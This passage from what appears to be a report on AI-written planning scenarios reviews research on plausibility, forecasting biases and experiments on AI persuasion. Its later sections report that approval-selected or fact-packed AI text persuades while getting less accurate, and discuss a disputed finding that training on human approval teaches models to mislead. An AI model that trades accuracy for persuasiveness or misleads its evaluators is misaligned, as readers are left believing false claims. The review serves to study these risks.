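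Raters who accept most drafts will often agree by chance. Suppose two officials each accept 80% of drafts as plausible. Even if they judged at random, they would agree on 68% of drafts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, halfway between 68% and 100%, they score 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. When raters talk until they agree on a label for each scenario, as Crawford and Wright's did, their final agreement doesn't show how much they disagreed at first.

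A high kappa would mean that the ministry's criteria are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. Raters can also confirm that a draft is complete, with named actors, dates and an explanation of how each step leads to the next. But their ratings can't establish that it is true, because raters can share the same mistaken assumption.

### Why plausibility favours the familiar

Planners widely assume that plausibility makes scenarios effective, but there is little research on how users judge it, as Schmidt-Scheele (2020) points out in *'Plausible' energy scenarios*. The existing research suggests that people compare a new story with their current picture of the world. In a 2019 study by Walton and colleagues, participants in scenario planning explicitly drew on their own past experience. If people judge plausibility this way, they will tend to reject the very futures that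 scenarios are supposed to bring to their attention.

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "plausible" broadens people's thinking as planners intend. They showed 264 graduates diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and British house prices, along with the latest figure for each. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and the third "surprising" ones.

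For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. The difference between the first two was small and only just statistically significant, and for COVID-19 deaths those two groups did not differ significantly. The "surprising" group had wider ranges on both topics. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

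The participants were members of the public who spent about 20 minutes alone at a computer, so a good facilitator with a room of experts might get better results with the word "plausible". Wider ranges also aren't necessarily more accurate. Still, the result undermines the claim that plausibility frees people from thinking in probabilities. It also suggests a change the ministry could easily test, which is to ask for surprising disruptions where the OECD's prompts ask for plausible ones, although a language model may not react to the word as people do.

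Familiarity affects which scenarios people read. Braunreiter et al. (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives at Swiss energy utilities often kept to a few of the many published scenarios, partly because they knew the publisher and the style of report. A report by the Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, describes scenarios as products of the institutions, models and people behind them, and of assumptions about what is plausible that their makers don't always state. The centre reviewed more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 and compared them with what happened.

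Most years resemble the one before, so an official who rejected every strange draft would usually be right. But a ministry needs scenarios mainly for the unusual years. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener recognized this difficulty in 1967, in a passage Bradfield quotes: "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible".

### Judging the strategy instead of the story

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed long after Kahn's time there, avoids part of this problem. Planners who use it start with a proposed strategy and search many possible futures for the ones in which the strategy fails, instead of first asking which story to believe.

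Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* describes how that search works. The planner runs a computer model many times with different inputs and sets a threshold between acceptable results and failures. An algorithm then searches for what the failures have in common, and the planner assesses the candidates and picks the most useful. The ministry might simulate 5,000 futures with different premiums, trade growth and rival ports, and mark those in which the expansion loses money. Perhaps most of these combine slow trade growth with a large rival port, whatever happens on the canal. That combination becomes the scenario. The ministry considers it because the plan fails there, even if nobody would have found it plausible enough to write down.

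The approach also changes how the ministry compares its options. Alongside the earlier figures for the full expansion, suppose that building in two phases would gain 120 million euros if traffic holds and lose 100 million if half of it disappears. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same future.

| Option (millions of euros) | Traffic holds | Half is lost | Largest regret |
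|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | +200 | −600 | 600 |
| Build in two phases | +120 | −100 | 100 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Building in phases is never the best option in hindsight, but it is always close to the best. It has the highest expected value if the chance of the loss is between about 14% and 55%. An economist who puts that chance at 18% and an official persuaded by the story that it is about 50% can therefore agree to build in phases without settling who is right about the port.

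Someone still has to judge what is plausible when choosing the model and the range of each input, and a planner who can't imagine trade shrinking won't simulate it. *Reinvigorating the scenario technique to expand uncertainty consideration* criticises climate and energy studies for using a handful of scenarios that capture only a subset of future uncertainties. Thousands of simulated futures can have the same fault if they all come from one narrow model. The share of runs in which the expansion loses money also depends on the ranges the planner entered, so a loss in 30% of the runs does not mean a 30% chance of failure.

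Sometimes no robust option exists. A half-dredged deep-water channel is of little use, so the engineers may rule out building in phases. The ministry then has to build everything or nothing, and it again needs a probability for step (d).

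## Experiments on what reading a scenario does to judgment

If the ministry needs a probability for step (d), it will probably ask the official who has just read the draft. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how stories affect such estimates, using human-written scenarios.

### A story rated above one of its own parts

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, even though the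 suspension alone can't be less probable than the two together. Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy.

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, much as the rival port in step (c) gives the official a reason for the lost traffic. The effect was smaller in a second pair of questions, where the forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this was because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind as a cause.

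Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of a causal link with a simpler question. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the question gave the age of a different, unrelated man instead, only 29% of another group made the mistake. Planners expect a scenario to explain how each event leads to the next, so they are asking for the kind of link that made the mistake more common.

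The Istanbul forecasters have a reasonable defence, which is that each of them saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Reading about an invasion of Poland reminds someone of one route to a diplomatic crisis, and they may sensibly think the crisis more likely than someone who overlooked that route. On this view, the group with the shorter question had failed to imagine the invasion, and the scenario did what planners want by pointing it out. The same could be true of an official who had never considered a rival port. But this defence doesn't apply to the students, who saw both statements about the heart attack side by side, or to a dice game in which 65% of the students playing for real money bet on a sequence of rolls that contained the whole of a shorter, and therefore more likely, alternative.

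The wording of a question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, the share fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when students estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating the combination. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that asking about frequencies makes many such biases disappear. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the dispute.

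The ministry could try the same wording by asking the official to imagine 100 futures that start from today, and to say in how many a rival port opens, in how many the ministry's port loses half its traffic, and in how many both happen. Imaginary futures are harder to count than men in a survey, so the improvement may be smaller. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their questions to produce the error and warned that their results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

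### One question split into many stories

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' political forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes generally made better forecasts.

Tetlock also put some of the experts through scenario exercises, including one on whether Canada would break up. When they first answered that simple question, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave probabilities to many more specific futures, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Econlib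 (2006), an economics website, reports that foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most. Their expertise may have increased the error by helping them see how each story could come about.

A common remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one again. Tetlock's experts did this, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

The port example shows why rescaling may not help. Suppose an official first gives the loss of half the traffic a probability of 0.18, which leaves 0.82 for every other outcome. The official then considers four main causes separately and gives 0.15 to the canal story, 0.10 to a recession, 0.08 to a new rail link and 0.07 to a long dock strike, for a total of 0.40. If the official leaves the other outcomes at 0.82, the probabilities add up to 1.22, and rescaling lowers the probability of the loss only to 0.40 / 1.22, or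 about 0.33. The full expansion breaks even at a loss probability of 0.25, so the official would switch from building to cancelling without any new evidence about the port.

A scenario can sometimes correct an estimate that was too low, as the official's 0.18 might have been because it left out the dock strike. But in Tetlock's exercises, Econlib notes, the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, both for Canada and for the Japanese economy. Two countries are very few outcomes to judge a method by, and the Canadian outcome was close, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. The sums are stronger evidence than the outcomes, because probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens to Canada.

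### Scenario training scored against outcomes

Tetlock later took part in a much larger test, a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The first year had 85 questions with known results and 1,593 participants, not counting those who traded in a prediction market.

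Scenario training made forecasts more accurate, but probability training helped more. For people working alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. (These scores add the squared errors for all possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question they are twice what the simpler formula gives.) In the middle two weeks, people working alone scored 0.40 with or without scenario training, and 0.36 with probability training. Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training for the second year.

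This looks like the opposite of Tetlock's earlier result, but the scenario course also warned people against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving a complete set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1.0, which was the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The tournament can't separate the benefit of imagining more futures from the benefit of that warning. It does suggest that the inflation is avoidable, and that a ministry whose staff work with scenarios should also teach them to check that their probabilities add up to 1.0.

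### A day with a scenario at an ocean port

The closest experiments to the ministry's case took place in American transport planning. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The hosts invited executives, carriers, planners and other specialists for their knowledge and told them that their advice would inform real plans.

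A few days before the workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment on a list over the next 30 years, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each expert read the assigned scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it with their group and rated the investments for that future. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, the groups presented their scenarios and ratings to each other, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

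At the port, 71% of the 404 recommendations changed after the morning session, counting those where only the expert's confidence changed. Overall, 47% of the changed judgments became more favourable and 53% less favourable, but the direction depended on how the investment had done in the expert's assigned future. When it had done well, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, and when it had done badly, 69% became less favourable.

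Each expert read about a randomly assigned future, and the questionnaire asked what the agency should do, not what it should do if that future came true. An official who reads only the draft in which the port loses half its traffic would therefore probably become less willing to expand, while one who reads a story about returning shipping lines would probably become more willing. The effect is moderate, since more than a third of the changed judgments about the successful investments went the other way. Experts who had been certain beforehand were also less likely to change their judgments, and changed only 37% of them.

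By the end of the day the experts had seen all the scenarios, and their average confidence was almost the same as at the start, 0.814 against 0.811, even though 198 of the 285 judgments available for the comparison had changed. At the state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, and overall confidence again showed no significant shift.

At the federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Before the workshop, 65% of their answers favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible of four options. Afterwards 50% did, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. For the ministry, a similar shift would mean more support for building in two phases. That would be an improvement only if the flexibility is worth its cost, which the experiment did not measure.

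None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some answers would have changed just because people answered the same question twice. The morning session also combined a story, a video, a discussion and a vote in front of colleagues, so the story may not have caused all of the change. At the federal agency, the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

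### Benefits among students

Phadnis and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on confidence, which gave contradictory results. In 1993 Schoemaker had business students work on strategic questions of their own choice, such as their company's market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast trends such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and the business students knew more about their subject, so either difference could explain the contradiction.

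*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment on decision-making with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts appear as a gain or as a loss. An official with this bias might approve an expansion that is likely to "keep half the traffic" and reject one that is likely to "lose half the traffic". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. Students who have just spent time on a careful exercise may well think they made a good decision.

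A strategy game gives a more objective measure. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play several rounds of a game in which a strategy that worked at first stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, which is a problem for a port with years of rising traffic. The researchers also designed the game so that switching was right. In a market where the old strategy still worked, the same readiness to switch would have lost the players money.

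### Better writing and belief

None of these experiments varied the quality of the writing. Coons (2019) did so in a doctoral dissertation, *Crafting the “Myths of the Future”*. Coons ran scenario workshops for a team at a consumer goods company and, overnight, wrote four scenarios about the team's future, using a checklist from the literature on good scenario writing. Coons then made a bad version of each by shortening it, making it less cohesive, removing the subheadings and adding grammatical mistakes. The 165 readers were 83 team members who had attended a workshop and 82 people who had not. They filled in a questionnaire designed for films, video games and virtual reality, which includes a score for how natural and believable the content seems.

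Readers who hadn't attended a workshop rated the good versions 3.67 for realism and the bad versions 2.97, on a five-point scale. Those who had attended rated them almost the same, at 3.85 and 3.86. An official who receives a finished draft from an AI is in the same position as the first group, which is a reason to suspect that polish affects how believable the official finds it.

The evidence is weak, though. Coons could not assign readers at random, and 11 of the 41 outsiders who read the good versions worked for the company, while none of those who read the bad versions did. The outsiders with the good versions also gave higher scores for dizziness, headaches and other discomfort (2.38 against 1.27), which is hard to attribute to better writing. They may simply have given higher scores to everything. The workshop participants had already worked with the good versions, so they knew what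 the bad ones were meant to say. Because the bad versions were shorter, the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of the amount of detail.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A scenario can distort a probability estimate without changing the choice that depends on it. The port official's estimate for step (d) rose from 0.18 to 0.33, but building in two phases has the highest expected value at either figure, so an experimenter who recorded only the choice would see no harm. If the engineers ruled out building in phases, the same shift would change the decision. Studies of choices can therefore correctly report benefits or no effect even when studies of probabilities correctly report serious errors.

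The number of scenarios also matters, though probably less than how people use them. A single scenario moved the port experts towards whatever suited that future. Several scenarios left their average confidence unchanged, perhaps because their effects offset each other. But Tetlock's experts also considered many futures, and the probabilities they assigned rose with each one. This is probably because they judged each story separately, whereas the transport experts compared all the scenarios in one discussion, with every group's ratings on a single slide. If so, sending the ministry four AI drafts instead of one will help only if someone has to compare them.

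Most of the benefits were found among people who did more than read. The transport experts spent a day questioning scenarios that others had written. Healey and Hodgkinson's players imagined the futures themselves, and Mellers and colleagues' volunteers learned a technique that they could use all year. An official who reads a finished draft in 20 minutes does none of this, and resembles the forecasters in Istanbul more than the experts at the American port. The favourable studies are therefore poor evidence for AI-written scenarios unless the ministry also holds a workshop. These explanations are partly guesswork, because no experiment varied the measure, the number of scenarios and the reader's involvement together.

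### The missing long-run results

Phadnis and colleagues asked about investments over 30 years but collected the last answers on the day of the workshop, so they don't know how long the changes lasted or whether the agencies made the right investments. Of the experiments described here, the tournament came closest to a test against real events, but its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and step (d) takes about 36 times as long.

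One survey from 2001 linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful companies may be more likely to have the time and money for it. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) reviewed 137 articles and judged the evidence for the benefits of scenario planning insufficient. Much of it came from practitioners' accounts of their own projects, and there were too few large studies to combine the results statistically.

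A proper trial would be very hard to run. Suppose reading scenarios raised the share of port expansions that pay off from 50% to 60%, a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 ports that used scenarios and 390 that didn't, and would have to wait ten years for the traffic figures.

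## Experiments comparing how persuasive AI text is with how accurate it is

Researchers need to know the right answers to compare how persuasive an AI's text is with how accurate it is. Nobody will know those answers for the port until the ten years are up, so the experiments use political facts, common sense, exam results and a share price one month ahead. Unlike the older studies of scenarios, these experiments test text that language models wrote, and most can show whether readers came to believe something false.

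### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 adults in the UK discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims made by the persuading models. On a sample of claims, the rating model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

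Reward modelling, one of the methods the researchers tested, is similar to having an official pick the draft that reads best. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Selecting for appeal therefore made the text slightly less accurate, whereas even a weak positive correlation between appeal and accuracy would have made it more accurate.

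Supervised fine-tuning trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, while persuasion barely changed (+0.26, which could easily be chance). So training on persuasive text doesn't always make a model less accurate. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

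The most persuasive instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A ministry might well ask for the same thing in good faith. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) followed this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Using 25 and 10 as round figures, that is about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, compared with 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. An official who checked every claim would learn more from the longer text, but without checking would take in more than four times as many errors.

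The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the link between persuasion and inaccuracy is that a model prompted to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

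Newer models also get much of their persuasiveness from how much they write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. A strict word limit might therefore reduce how much an AI draft sways an official, though the shorter text wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

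These experiments differ from the ministry's situation in two ways. First, the participants had a conversation, whereas the official reads a document. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model, so reading alone still had most of the effect. Second, the models were told to persuade, which a ministry wouldn't do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday requests for advice, without any instruction to persuade, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, but that category is broad enough to include most reasoned answers. The users were also simulated, so the audit doesn't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that the fact-heavy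 style is normal for the models.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

These experiments measured political opinions, which have no correct answer to check against, so they can't show whether people were led to a wrong conclusion. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, avoided that problem and measured plausibility directly. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for every answer and another against it. Five people then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

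Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average ratings by 0.47 points on one test and 0.45 on the other, while arguments for right answers lowered theirs by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that seeing someone argue for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Arguments against an answer had larger effects, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a full point.

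The arguments only described circumstances in which an answer would or wouldn't hold, and contained no new evidence. For example, one question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Scenarios often work in the same way. A paragraph in the port draft might explain that a shipping line can take the longer route if its customers are willing to wait, which makes step (b) easier to believe without showing that the customers are willing.

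The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, so some of the change may be due to the raters rather than the arguments. That doesn't explain the difference among the new raters, who rated wrong answers more than 0.9 points higher after reading an argument for the answer than after reading one against it.

### Advice without feedback

A change in a plausibility rating matters only if it changes what people do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it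 was right.

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people were right. People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggeration put readers off. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

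This is weaker evidence of harm than it might seem. Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but the experiment didn't find this. The AI was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation made people follow it 5 points more often whether it was right or wrong, they would gain 3.5 points of accuracy on the right predictions and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss that net gain of 2 points. The more worrying result for a ministry is that the explanations didn't help people notice which predictions were wrong.

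Those participants had feedback after every decision, which the port official won't have. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they went on to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so it's reasonable to conclude that people couldn't tell the two assistants apart.

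The participants in the first of these experiments were psychology students, and the questions were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% of them right. A shipping specialist would know more about ports than the students knew about physics. But the students could have worked out the answers by careful reasoning, and nobody can work out the port's traffic in year ten that way.

### Executives and a share price

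Only one of these studies asked professionals to forecast a real event. For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders recruited about 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that each participant saw a chart of chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to each other.

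The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and accurate. Among other explanations, Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the AI relied on past trends, that people deferred to it as an apparent authority, and that it lacks the emotional caution a person might feel when seeing a steep price rise.

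The accuracy result is much less secure than it would normally be with 300 participants, because they all forecast the same price on the same date. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the more optimistic group would probably have been more accurate. The rise in optimism and confidence is better supported, since it doesn't depend on how the shares performed. The experiment also had no third group that reconsidered its forecasts without ChatGPT or colleagues. Comparing each group's revised forecasts with its first ones is therefore the only way to tell whether ChatGPT made forecasts worse or colleagues made them better.

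A separate study of language models makes the explanation about trends more credible. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast short-term returns from past prices. Individual stocks tend to reverse direction over such periods, but the models' forecasts continued recent trends. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. In the port scenario, an AI might similarly project a long increase in insurance premiums from a recent rise. Whether that would be a mistake depends on conditions at the canal, since premiums may not reverse as quickly as share prices.

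### A disputed result from 2024

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate, but this finding needs more caution than it usually gets. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code for the reading test, in which a model had to answer questions about long stories. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The model that assigned the rewards didn't see the story. Training under these conditions can hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it can still make its answers more convincing.

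Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the two reading setups, with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human readers, and they accept the general point that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, though the original paper doesn't mention that the stories were cut.

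The dispute affects the earlier estimate for the port that a draft has a 37% chance of being sound once an official accepts it. That estimate assumes the official accepts 65% of unsound drafts, a rate taken from the reading setup that Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat, in which the rewarding model also worked without the story. The rate is probably too high for subjects on which a model can learn the truth. It may be less misleading for year ten of a scenario, because neither the AI that writes the draft nor the people who approve it have the information to settle the question.

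### Adding the opposing case

A possible remedy is to show the official the case against the scenario as well. Palta and colleagues tested this by giving some raters both arguments at once. The table shows how much higher people and models rated right answers than wrong ones, averaged over the two common-sense tests. A larger gap means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Raters | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
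|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| OpenAI models | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Other models | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

People did slightly better when they read arguments for both sides than when they read only one, but clearly worse than when they read none. They already knew most of the answers, and well-written arguments for both sides made the right answers look less certain.

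Debate experiments are more encouraging, probably because they use questions that people can't already answer. In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, replying to each other over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The share of people who picked the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the false claim half the time, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

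A final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. The ministry could apply this with little effort by having several officials read the cases for and against the scenario and write down their verdicts before they meet.

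Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage for debate on a subject where people had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The Brier score was 0.231 with a debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 people would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

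Much of the damage came from cases where the judge was right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Only 49% of those judges kept their correct answer. But the adviser was wrong about half the time by design, which is a poor record for a modern AI system. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Roughly, then, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would bring judges to 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 = 70%, the same as the debate. A single adviser more accurate than that would do better than the debate, provided that people reacted to it in the same way.

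The value of an opposing case depends on how reliable the AI is on the question. A good model with web access is probably right about today's insurance premium far more than 70% of the time, so a staged debate would mostly create doubt. Nobody knows how often the model is right about whether shipping lines will stay away once premiums fall, so a second draft arguing that they will return seems worth the few minutes it takes. It would help most if both sides had to cite past disruptions that an official can look up. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the side arguing for the truth had sources to cite, but neither side would have them for step (d) itself.

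### LLM judges and argument

Having an LLM judge weigh the arguments instead, as a ministry with a hundred drafts might want to, would have made the problem worse on Palta and colleagues' questions. An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as it raised people's. Arguments against right answers lowered the ratings from OpenAI's models by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for models from other developers. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, so OpenAI's models may have given extra weight to text that resembled their own. The models behaved more sensibly than people in one respect, since a supporting argument raised their ratings of right answers.

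Carro and colleagues found large differences in how reading a debate changed models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% correct. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change could be due to chance, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three started well above the human judges, so they had more correct answers to lose. A ministry can't assume that a judge that knows the facts will still answer correctly after reading a fluent argument against them.

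Adding judges didn't help by itself. Carro and colleagues also set up panels in which instructions gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, a lone correct judge still gave in more often (26%) than a lone incorrect one (18%). In panels that mixed models from several developers, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. This is some support for checking a scenario with models from different companies and, when only one model is available, for counting the separate votes of its copies.

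Some evidence favors LLM judges. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Most of the models in these studies are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may resist bad arguments better. A ministry could test this by giving its chosen judge questions with known answers, each paired with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, before relying on it for the port.

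### From these tasks to a ten-year scenario

The political experiments are most useful to a ministry for judging the parts of a draft that describe the present. Claims about today's premium or last year's traffic are the same kind that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, and an instruction to pack in evidence could plausibly make an AI less careful with such claims. The experiments are of little use for judging the forecasts, because no fact-checker can rate the claim that a rival port will open by year six.

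The common-sense questions are closer to what the official does when judging plausibility, but Palta's raters already had good answers and became less clear about them after reading an argument. An official has no comparable knowledge of the port in ten years' time, and may find an argument harder to resist. But an experienced official may also be more suspicious of a claim about shipping than most people are of a harmless remark about bedrooms. Palta and colleagues note that facts may also limit what anyone can argue in technical subjects.

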